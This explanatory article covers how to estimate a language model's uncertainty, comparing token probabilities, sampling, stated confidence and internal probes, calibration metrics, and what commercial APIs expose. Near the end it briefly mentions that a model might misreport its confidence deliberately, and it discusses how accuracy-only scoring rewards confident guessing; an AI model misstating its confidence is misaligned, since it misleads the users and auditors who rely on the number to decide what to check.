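# Estimating a language model's uncertainty through an API and from its internal activations

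## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece, and the answer tends to read equally well whether it is true or false. Uncertainty estimation means trying to give the answer, or the question, a number that tracks how likely the model is to be right. A hospital might use the number to decide which answers a doctor should check, and an outside auditor might use it to judge how far to trust a deployed system. The auditor's access to the model determines what they can measure. Many commercial models are available only through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text and sometimes a few probabilities. Anyone who has the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, can also record its internal computation.

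### From a question to an answer

When a language model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The splits need not follow spelling. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives D/EEP/SEE/K as an example of how a model might split "DEEPSEEK". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

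The last hidden state at the end of the prompt determines what comes next. The model multiplies it by a large matrix to get logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as

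p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h)),

where h is the last hidden state, LN a rescaling step and W the matrix.

For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5.0 for "Canberra", 3.6 for "Sydney" and 2.0 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 148.4, 36.6 and 7.4, so the probabilities are 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. The log-probability of "Canberra" is the natural logarithm of 0.77, or −0.26. The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. About one run in four would name the wrong city. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and at a low temperature the model almost always picks the most probable token. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to have low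 probabilities even when they are right.

Each family of uncertainty methods measures at a different point on this path. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, takes the hidden states as input, so using one requires access to the weights. Log-probability methods use the output of the softmax. Sampling methods run the whole path several times and compare the answers, so they need only text. Verbalized confidence also needs only text, since the user asks the model for a number. But the model produces "90%" by sampling tokens, just as it produced "Canberra", and nothing in that process forces the 90% to match the 0.77.

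### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

The question about Australia has one right answer, so the probability that went to Sydney reflects weak knowledge. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Other questions would leave even a perfectly informed model with several candidates. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not name a sport. Uncertainty that lies in the question or the task is called aleatoric. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that this also covers cases where the model has the answer and there are many good ways to give it.

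The right remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. If a question is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification. If the model lacks knowledge, it should hedge or search, or a better model should be used. More training data can reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, but it won't clarify a question that doesn't say which sport it is about. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction but acknowledges that nobody can fully separate the two kinds in practice.

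Ambiguity in the question and gaps in the model's knowledge are hard to tell apart, partly because most methods look at answers, which both can affect. The usual way to isolate ambiguity is to write several clarifications of the question, have the model answer each one, and treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues prove that this method can miss ambiguity and can also find it in clear questions. For example, "When did The Office end?" could mean the British series or the American one. If a model has learned only the American date and gives it under both readings, the answers agree and the method misses the ambiguity. When the question is clear but the model is guessing, two rewordings with the same meaning can get different answers, which the method counts as ambiguity.

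Their alternative is to count the distinct interpretations without asking for answers. Across three benchmarks, this picked out ambiguous inputs slightly better than the answer-based methods, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also took much less computation, but 0.63 is still not good. A score based on how much answers vary is best read as a mix of both kinds of uncertainty, unless someone has already removed the ambiguous questions.

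### The question and the answer

Suppose someone asks the model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Uncertainty about the question is the spread of these answers, usually measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 bits when all ten answers agree and 3.32 bits when all ten differ; here it is 1.16 bits. Confidence applies to a particular answer, and by simple counting it is 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the question alone, and confidence as C(x, y), a function of the question and one answer.

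If the system happens to display "Sydney", U(x) does not change, though the user would want to know that this answer was a minority result. Researchers still often convert an uncertainty score into a confidence score and attach it to whatever answer the system gave. This does little harm when the displayed answer is also the most common one, which is likely at a low temperature.

### Why uncertain is not the same as wrong

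A model can be uncertain and still be right, or be wrong without showing any uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Asking again exposes these errors because the answers differ. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model has learned from its training data, which it repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies these self-consistent errors and suggests widespread misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause, but does not test this.

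A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can answer wrongly with high certainty even when they demonstrably know the right answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results for a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on questions that ask for a choice between two candidates. Two simpler questions check whether the model knows the facts that decide each choice. At its high setting, GPT-5.2 got both checks right and still chose wrongly in 159 of 2,546 cases, or 6%. It chose wrongly 37% of the time with one check right, and 8 times out of 17 with neither right, which is about what guessing would produce. Knowledge therefore matters a great deal but doesn't guarantee a right answer. Across the models in that work, stated confidence was usually lower on wrong answers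 than on right ones, but it was often still high.

Researchers commonly call these failures hallucinations, but they don't agree on what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some authors mean any false statement. Others mean a statement that a particular source doesn't support, so whether a statement counts depends on the source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

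For uncertainty estimation, hallucination is best defined narrowly, as a wrong answer that the model gives without any sign of doubt. Kim and colleagues argue for this definition because a confident falsehood, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. They re-tested 14 existing hallucination methods and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain responses more readily than confident errors, almost the reverse of what a user needs. (They also use "confabulation" for an error that survives every rephrasing they tried, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' meaning.) Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. They tested three small, dated models from the Mistral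 7B and Llama 2 families, so the details may not carry over to current systems.

### How to grade an uncertainty score

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. They have good discrimination if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. They have good calibration if about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers together and can't be judged from a single one.

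The invented example below has ten answers, six of them right, and two confidence scores for each.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 3 | no | 0.85 | 0.985 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| 5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| 7 | no | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| 8 | yes | 0.35 | 0.935 |
| 9 | no | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| 10 | no | 0.10 | 0.910 |

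The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score (a tie counts as half). Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 such pairs. Under score A, two right answers score higher than answer 3, five score higher than answer 7, and all six score higher than both answer 9 and answer 10. That is 19 pairs out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.79.

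Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the upper bin of score A holds six answers with an average confidence of 0.808 and an accuracy of 0.833, a gap of 0.025. The lower bin holds four, with an average confidence of 0.2875 and an accuracy of 0.25, a gap of 0.0375. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.0375 = 0.03. This low value is weak evidence of good calibration, because with ten bins the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.29, as most bins then hold a single answer. A reliable ECE requires many answers, and two values are comparable only if the bins are the same.

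The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It doesn't require bins, and lower is better. Score A has a Brier score of 0.17, and over two fifths of that comes from answer 3, the confident mistake.

Score B puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.79, but all its values are between 0.91 and 0.995. Its average confidence is 0.96, the accuracy is 0.6, and the two-bin ECE is 0.36. The Brier score rises to 0.36 as well. A score that gave every answer 0.6 would have the opposite problem. It would be perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it wouldn't help distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

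Real models also produce scores like B's. Wang and Zhang asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reason and then state its confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.73, but its ECE was 0.64. It answered about 26% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was around 91%.

Which property matters depends on how the score is used. If a person can check four of every ten answers, the score only needs to rank the answers by how likely they are to be wrong. With either score A or score B, the person would check answers 7 to 10, three of which are wrong, and five of the six unchecked answers would be right. Reporting a risk, such as "this answer has a 10% chance of being wrong", requires a calibrated score.

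Abstaining can go either way. A system that declines its least certain tenth of questions needs only discrimination, but a system that declines whenever the risk passes a fixed level needs calibration too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work out the rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t* points, it pays to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With three-quarters credit for abstaining, that means more than 75% sure. With half credit, a system that follows score A answers six of the ten questions above and earns 7 points. A system that follows score B answers all ten and earns 6. (Ordinary accuracy gives an abstention nothing, which makes guessing always the better policy, and these authors see that as a main reason why hallucinations persist.)

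Bad calibration is also easier to fix than bad ranking. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, one can fit a curve that maps 0.96 down to 0.6 and keeps the scores in the same order. Wang and Zhang reserve 50 questions per dataset for this tuning. Such a curve can't make a score with an AUROC of 0.5 better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a curve that fits one kind of question may be inaccurate on another.

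### Who decides what counts as right

All these measures depend on the column headed "Right?", which is harder to fill in than it looks. Multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code often allow an exact check. For free text, researchers usually have a grader compare the model's answer with a reference answer. The grader may be a formula for word overlap such as ROUGE, a measure of similarity between vectors that represent the two texts, or a second language model. Comparison with a fixed reference answer can wrongly reject a reply that most people would accept. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, which may say "in 1998" one time and "on 1 October 1998" the next.

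Random mistakes by the grader move every method's AUROC toward 0.5, but on average they don't change how the methods rank. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a grader flips each label with probability *p*, an AUROC of *A* becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With one label in ten flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

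Mistakes that the grader shares with the uncertainty score are worse, because they can make a bad method look good. Answer length is the clearest example. Long answers have a low total probability, so a method based on that probability rates them as uncertain. A word-overlap grader also tends to mark long answers wrong, since most of their words are missing from a short reference. A correct but wordy answer is then counted as an error that the method caught. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders and found that changing only the grader changed how the methods ranked. Using answer length alone as the uncertainty score competed well under the overlap and similarity graders but came last under model judges. The model judges also agreed best with human marks on 450 of the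 answers.

Sometimes, though, longer responses do contain more errors. Agnimo and colleagues used one dataset in which human annotators had marked statements that a source text did not support. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth, and token count predicted the errors better than any of the 46 estimators. A longer summary has more statements that could be wrong. Any comparison should therefore include a length baseline, whoever grades the responses.

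The choice of grader can also make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader that made each method look best. One method, which scores an answer by the lowest log-probability of any of its tokens, ranked in the top three on 12.5% of their datasets when they averaged several judges, and on 50% when they used the grader that favored it. They recommend averaging over several judge models and prompts. The standard deviation of the estimated AUROC can reach 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halves it. An AUROC lead of 0.02 or 0.03 from one judge and one prompt is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another.

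## What does an API show, and what does it leave out?

Before choosing a method, an auditor has to find out what the API returns. Several of the newest commercial models return less information than the ones they replaced.

### Three levels of access

With text-only access, the auditor sends a prompt and gets text back. For the question about Australia, the auditor sees "Canberra" but not how probable "Sydney" was. The auditor can ask again, reword the question or ask the model how sure it is.

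With log-probability access, the API also returns the log-probability of each token in the reply and those of the *k* most probable tokens at each step, where *k* is usually at most 20. In the three-token example, one request would return −0.26 for "Canberra", −1.66 for "Sydney" and −3.26 for "Melbourne".

With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights. They can do everything the other two levels allow and can also train probes on the hidden states.

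With the weights, an auditor can also score any text, including an answer the model would almost never give. The auditor feeds in the question followed by the chosen answer and reads the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this method to measure how strongly open models favor a particular action, such as emailing a particular address. They sum the log-odds of each token in the action, log *q* − log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the token's probability. For the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they instead force the model to choose between options.

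An API can come close to this if it allows prefilling, where the user writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. An auditor with both prefilling and log-probabilities could enter an answer one token at a time and look up the log-probability of each next token, as long as that token was among the top *k*.

### What the main providers return

As of late November 2026, Claude models give text-only access. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude with OpenAI's software library, lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored and their field in the reply as always empty, so an auditor who asks for them gets no error and no numbers. The auditor also can't change how randomly Claude 4.7 and later models sample. These models return an error for any temperature below 1, and the API caps higher values at 1. They also reject any value of top_p except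 the default, 0.99, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, so the rarest tokens are never sampled. Each request returns one reply, so ten samples take ten requests.

Someone who uses Claude through another company may not notice these limits. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, a request with a temperature of 0.5 still succeeds, but the setting has no effect. An experiment meant to compare low and high temperatures would then compare two sets of samples drawn at the same temperature.

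Prefilling is also unavailable on the newest Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models return an error for a prefilled reply, and developers can't turn off the models' reasoning.

What OpenAI's API shows depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top_p and log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. For the slightly older GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings only when reasoning is on, which implies that they work when it is off. Developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor can therefore probably get token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but the model may then make different mistakes than it makes for users who leave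 reasoning on.

Access to log-probabilities varies among earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer quoted an error message that rules them out for reasoning models but did get some from GPT-5.1. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left Claude and GPT-5 models out of its experiments on the grounds that neither family exposes log-probabilities, which is slightly too strong for GPT-5. Another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, has a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from the older GPT-4.1 nano.

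OpenAI's API accepts text in the model's role, but according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the model treats that text as a message from earlier in the conversation. The model presumably then starts a new reply, whereas with prefilling it would continue the supplied text. The API returns log-probabilities only for text the model writes, so an auditor can't directly score an answer they supply.

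Google is the main exception among the large providers. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The API returns a value for the chosen token and for the top candidates at each step. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, gives the allowed range as 1 to 20 candidates. Google Cloud suggests using the log-probabilities to find less confident predictions and says a low value can be a sign of hallucination. An auditor still has to check which Google interface they are using, because a developer reported in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the newer interface lacked the log-probability settings.

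Across the wider market, log-probabilities are available for a minority of models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 of them. These included every available model from xAI, the GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. They also found that the values vary between identical requests, because a provider processes requests in batches with other users' and may send them to different chips. A single reading is therefore slightly noisy, and an auditor should average several. (Chauvin and colleagues use such averages to notice when a provider has changed a model.)

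Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users see little of it. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers can get a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on Claude 5 models. Several Claude models may also refuse prompts that try to get the reasoning into the answer. OpenAI offers optional summaries, and it can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can't read but can send back in the next request. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a count of reasoning tokens for xAI's Grok models on Google's platform, but no separate field for the reasoning itself.

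A summary of a model's reasoning is a weak basis for judging its uncertainty. If the model went back and forth between Sydney and Canberra before settling on one, the summary might leave that out. The approximate length of the reasoning is easier to get, because Anthropic bills for the hidden tokens. But long reasoning doesn't necessarily mean doubt, since a hard problem can take many steps even when the model makes no mistakes.

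Watermarks are a smaller complication when comparing repeated samples. Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies it as Claude's. Raschka explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens influence the random choice of the next token. Repeated samples from one prompt may therefore be less independent than they seem, depending on how the scheme generates its random numbers.

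### Why providers restrict these outputs

One reason providers limit what an API returns is that detailed outputs can help a competitor copy a model. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as valuable intellectual property at serious risk of theft. Chauvin and colleagues cite two earlier papers that used log-probabilities to learn proprietary details, including the size of a model's hidden states. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 gives no reason for dropping log-probabilities and temperature, so concern about copying is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation there.

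The restrictions can also work against model owners. Lu and colleagues developed a way to check whether a suspicious API is running a stolen copy of a model, but it requires the top-*k* log-probabilities. They consider this kind of check infeasible if the API returns only text.

### How much is lost at each step

For a given prompt, each stage on the path from hidden states to logits, probabilities and samples depends only on the stage before it (and, for the samples, on chance). A later stage therefore can't contain information about the question that was missing from an earlier one. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be some fact about each question, such as whether the model's most probable answer to it is right. Then, over any set of questions,

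I(Y; samples) ≤ I(Y; probabilities) ≤ I(Y; logits) ≤ I(Y; hidden states),

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, or how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The inequality gives only the direction of the loss, and the size of the loss differs greatly between steps.

Many different sets of contributions from the layers can add up to the same last hidden state, so an auditor can't recover the individual contributions from that vector alone. The model then rescales the vector, which removes its overall length. White-box access lets the auditor examine each layer's contribution, as well as the hidden states of earlier tokens, such as those in the question.

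Converting the rescaled hidden state to the full list of logits loses very little information. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so someone with all the logits and the matrix W could normally solve for the rescaled state. The softmax removes only one more number, the offset shared by all the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

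Most of the loss for an auditor with log-probability access comes from cutting the list to the top *k*. Chlenski and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let z be the rescaled last hidden state and u_t the vector in W that belongs to token *t*. The logit of *t* is the dot product z·u_t, so

log P(t) = z·u_t − C, where C = log Σ exp(z·u_i), summed over the whole vocabulary.

An auditor can't work out C from a handful of log-probabilities. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

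log P(t) − log P(s) = z·(u_t − u_s).

In the Australian example, −0.26 − (−1.66) = 1.40, which is also the gap between the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney", 5.0 − 3.6.

Each difference is a linear measurement of z along one direction, u_t − u_s. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 such measurements, one for each of the other tokens compared with the first. The differences between all other pairs follow by subtraction. If z has 4,096 dimensions, it could change in 4,077 independent directions without altering any of the 19 values. The twentieth number adds some information about C, but C depends nonlinearly on the scores of all the tokens. With a closed model, the auditor also doesn't know the vectors u_t, and so doesn't know which directions the 19 values measure.

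Log-probabilities are more useful than this suggests, because the 19 readings are the ones that separate the leading candidates for the next token. For a question with a one-token answer, they may contain much of what matters about the model's choice, even though they reveal little about the rest of z.

An API that returns only text reveals even less about the model's uncertainty. A single answer of "Canberra" looks the same whether its probability was 0.77 or 0.99, so the auditor has to repeat the question many times to tell these apart. Hidden reasoning leaves out more information, because the model may sample thousands of tokens before its answer and the API returns none of them.

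### Why more access doesn't guarantee a better estimate

The inequality compares the stages of a single computation, but an auditor can send many prompts, each of which produces a new hidden state and new readings. Chlenski and colleagues use this to study closed models. They take BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, delete one sentence of the prompt at a time, and record how the log-odds between the two answers change. If the hidden state z changes by Δz, the log-odds change by Δz·v, where v is the difference between the two answers' vectors. A large change means the model's prediction depended on the deleted sentence. They tested more than 27,000 deletions, and the method worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because those models return log-probabilities.

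This kind of experiment can be more informative than looking inside a model. Chlenski and colleagues also recorded attention patterns, which measure how much a model draws on each part of its input and are available only with white-box access. For a typical pair of open models, one model's attention patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in how the other responded to the deletions, while the first model's responses to the deletions explained about 40%. Attention is only one internal signal, and a probe trained to detect errors might do much better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a measurement is useful just because it comes from inside the model. The extra prompts also can't reconstruct any single hidden state, because each reading describes a different one.

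A second problem with the argument is that information can be present but hard to extract. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so the same inequality implies that the prompt contains at least as much information about *Y* as the hidden states do. Every auditor has the prompt, but an auditor can't tell from reading "What is the capital of Australia?" whether a particular model will answer correctly. Hidden states are useful because the model has already done a lot of computation on the question, and a simple classifier may be able to use the result.

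A probe has to find a pattern among the thousands of numbers in a model's hidden states, often from a limited set of labeled answers, and it may miss the pattern or fit noise. A log-probability from the model's output is a single number that needs little or no training to use. A probe can therefore do worse than an API method, although an auditor with the weights can always use both.

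## Can a model say how sure it is?

Asking a model for its confidence works with text-only access, and one request can return both the answer and the confidence. Researchers were trying this by 2022. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in work up to 2024, stated confidence beat token probabilities in some tests but was systematically too high.

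### Four ways to ask

The prompts below are shortened versions of ones researchers use, applied to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The replies are invented.

| Format | Prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Answer the question, then give your confidence from 0 to 1. | Canberra. Confidence: 0.95 |
| Several candidates | Give your two most likely answers, with a confidence for each. | Canberra: 0.90. Sydney: 0.25 |
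| Full distribution | List fewer than five possible answers, including "None of the above". Their probabilities must add up to 1. | Canberra: 0.80. Sydney: 0.12. Melbourne: 0.05. None of the above: 0.03 |
| Hedging words | Answer the question. If you are unsure, show how unsure in your wording. | I'm fairly sure it's Canberra. |

The first two follow templates in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), and the third follows *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025). The fourth reply has no number, so a second model, the judge, converts its wording into a number.

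In the second reply the probabilities add up to 1.15, although only one city can be the capital. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work in which this happened often. The distribution format prevents this, and "None of the above" covers the chance that every listed candidate is wrong. According to the paper, that format lowered the Brier score and ECE on several datasets, with the largest gains for small models. But it made both worse for Qwen3-4B on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, possibly because such problems have no short list of plausible answers to spread the probability over.

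### A comparison on 80 models

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence scores, hedging and token probabilities across 80 models, the newest from spring 2025. They took the questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions on subjects from law to physics. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation, an answer with a hedge if the model was unsure, and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

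They then scored the confidence of each reply in three ways. The first score was the number the model stated. The second was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply. For the third, the hedging score, they deleted the stated number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the rest sounded. Averaged over all the models, the hedging score beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE.

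That average hides a large difference between weak and strong models, as a few rows from their results show.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: number / tokens / hedging | ECE: number / tokens / hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.61 / 0.34 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.16 / 0.10 |
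| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.76 / – / 0.75 | 0.12 / – / 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.18 / 0.07 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.02 |

For the two small models, hedging does much better than the stated number. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The judge was therefore partly detecting broken replies, which is useful but different from detecting the model's doubt. Among models that answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly, the stated number had the higher AUROC slightly more than half the time. This evidence gives someone auditing a strong model little reason to prefer hedging.

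The study also dropped 17% of replies on average, because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them. Its token score is weak because it averages over the explanation as well as the answer, and most words in an explanation have little to do with whether the chosen option is right.

Reasoning may improve calibration mostly by raising accuracy. With reasoning on, the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, while its accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 90% without reasoning and 92% with it, so the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy rose. AUROC, which doesn't reward higher accuracy in itself, rose only from 0.70 to 0.75.

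### Why hedges need a reader

A fixed table that scores "probably" as 0.7 and "I'm not sure" as 0.3 would be simpler than a judge, but it would miss much of what a judge can detect. The judge's instructions include several example replies about when a television character becomes a profiler. One places the event in "either the first or second episode" of a season. It gets 0.5, though a table would treat it as certain because it has no hedging word. Another reply opens with "I'm not really sure about this", then names one episode, and gets 0.6.

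A table also doesn't show which claim a hedge applies to. In "Canberra is the capital, though most people would probably guess Sydney", "probably" applies to what people would guess, not to whether Canberra is the capital. Models may also differ in how accurate they are when they use the same phrase. An auditor could correct for that by measuring how often each model is right when it uses each phrase. But a model that relies on three or four stock phrases would still give many answers the same score, which limits how well the scores can rank them.

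Tao and colleagues checked that their judge understood individual phrases. They gave it 13, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", in sentences about everyday matters such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car. The judge's ratings generally followed the strength of the phrase. They didn't apply a fixed table to the models' real replies, so the study doesn't show how much context helped the judge. They acknowledge that they tested the judge only on a small scale.

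Even a perfect judge can only measure how sure a reply sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty by averaging, across the assertions in a reply, the gap between how decisive the wording is and how confident the model is by some other measure. The gap can be wide. Ji, Yu and colleagues found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction in the hidden states controls how much a model hedges, and that this direction correlates only moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

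### Why stated confidence drifts from the truth

A model's stated confidence is generated text, like its answer, and some numbers are common in text after "Confidence:". In one experiment, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions, too often for the score to help a user decide which answers to check. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) reports that models often fail to take their own answer into account when they rate it, and identifies this as a main cause of overconfidence.

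The confidence a model states also depends on how the prompt is worded. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked the same questions under 11 framings that called for different levels of confidence. For many questions, the same model stated a confidence above 75% under one framing and below 25% under another. An auditor who compares two models therefore has to use the same prompt for both, and should try more than one.

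Training on human preferences is the usual explanation for the upward drift in stated confidence. After learning to predict text, a model normally goes through further training that rewards replies people like or answers that are correct. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward whether it states 99% confidence or a more accurate 40%. Miao and Ungar write that this later training pushes stated confidence toward the top of the scale. In their experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of about 50% or less, and the instruction-tuned version stated 88%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that imitating example answers gives good calibration while reinforcement learning causes overconfidence, but its confidence score comes from token probabilities, not a stated number.

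The 80-model study complicates this account. For all six Qwen3 models that it tested both before and after this later training, the stated numbers improved on both AUROC and ECE. The token probabilities became worse calibrated in all six. A base model is bad at following a request to rate itself, so training can make the stated number more useful even as it damages calibration elsewhere. It would be wrong to conclude that all such training makes stated confidence worse. (A model might also misreport its confidence deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

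### How a model computes the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence, mainly from Gemma 3 27B, that a model does not look back at its answer when the user asks for a confidence, and does not read the confidence off its own token probabilities. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and later a request for a confidence rating.

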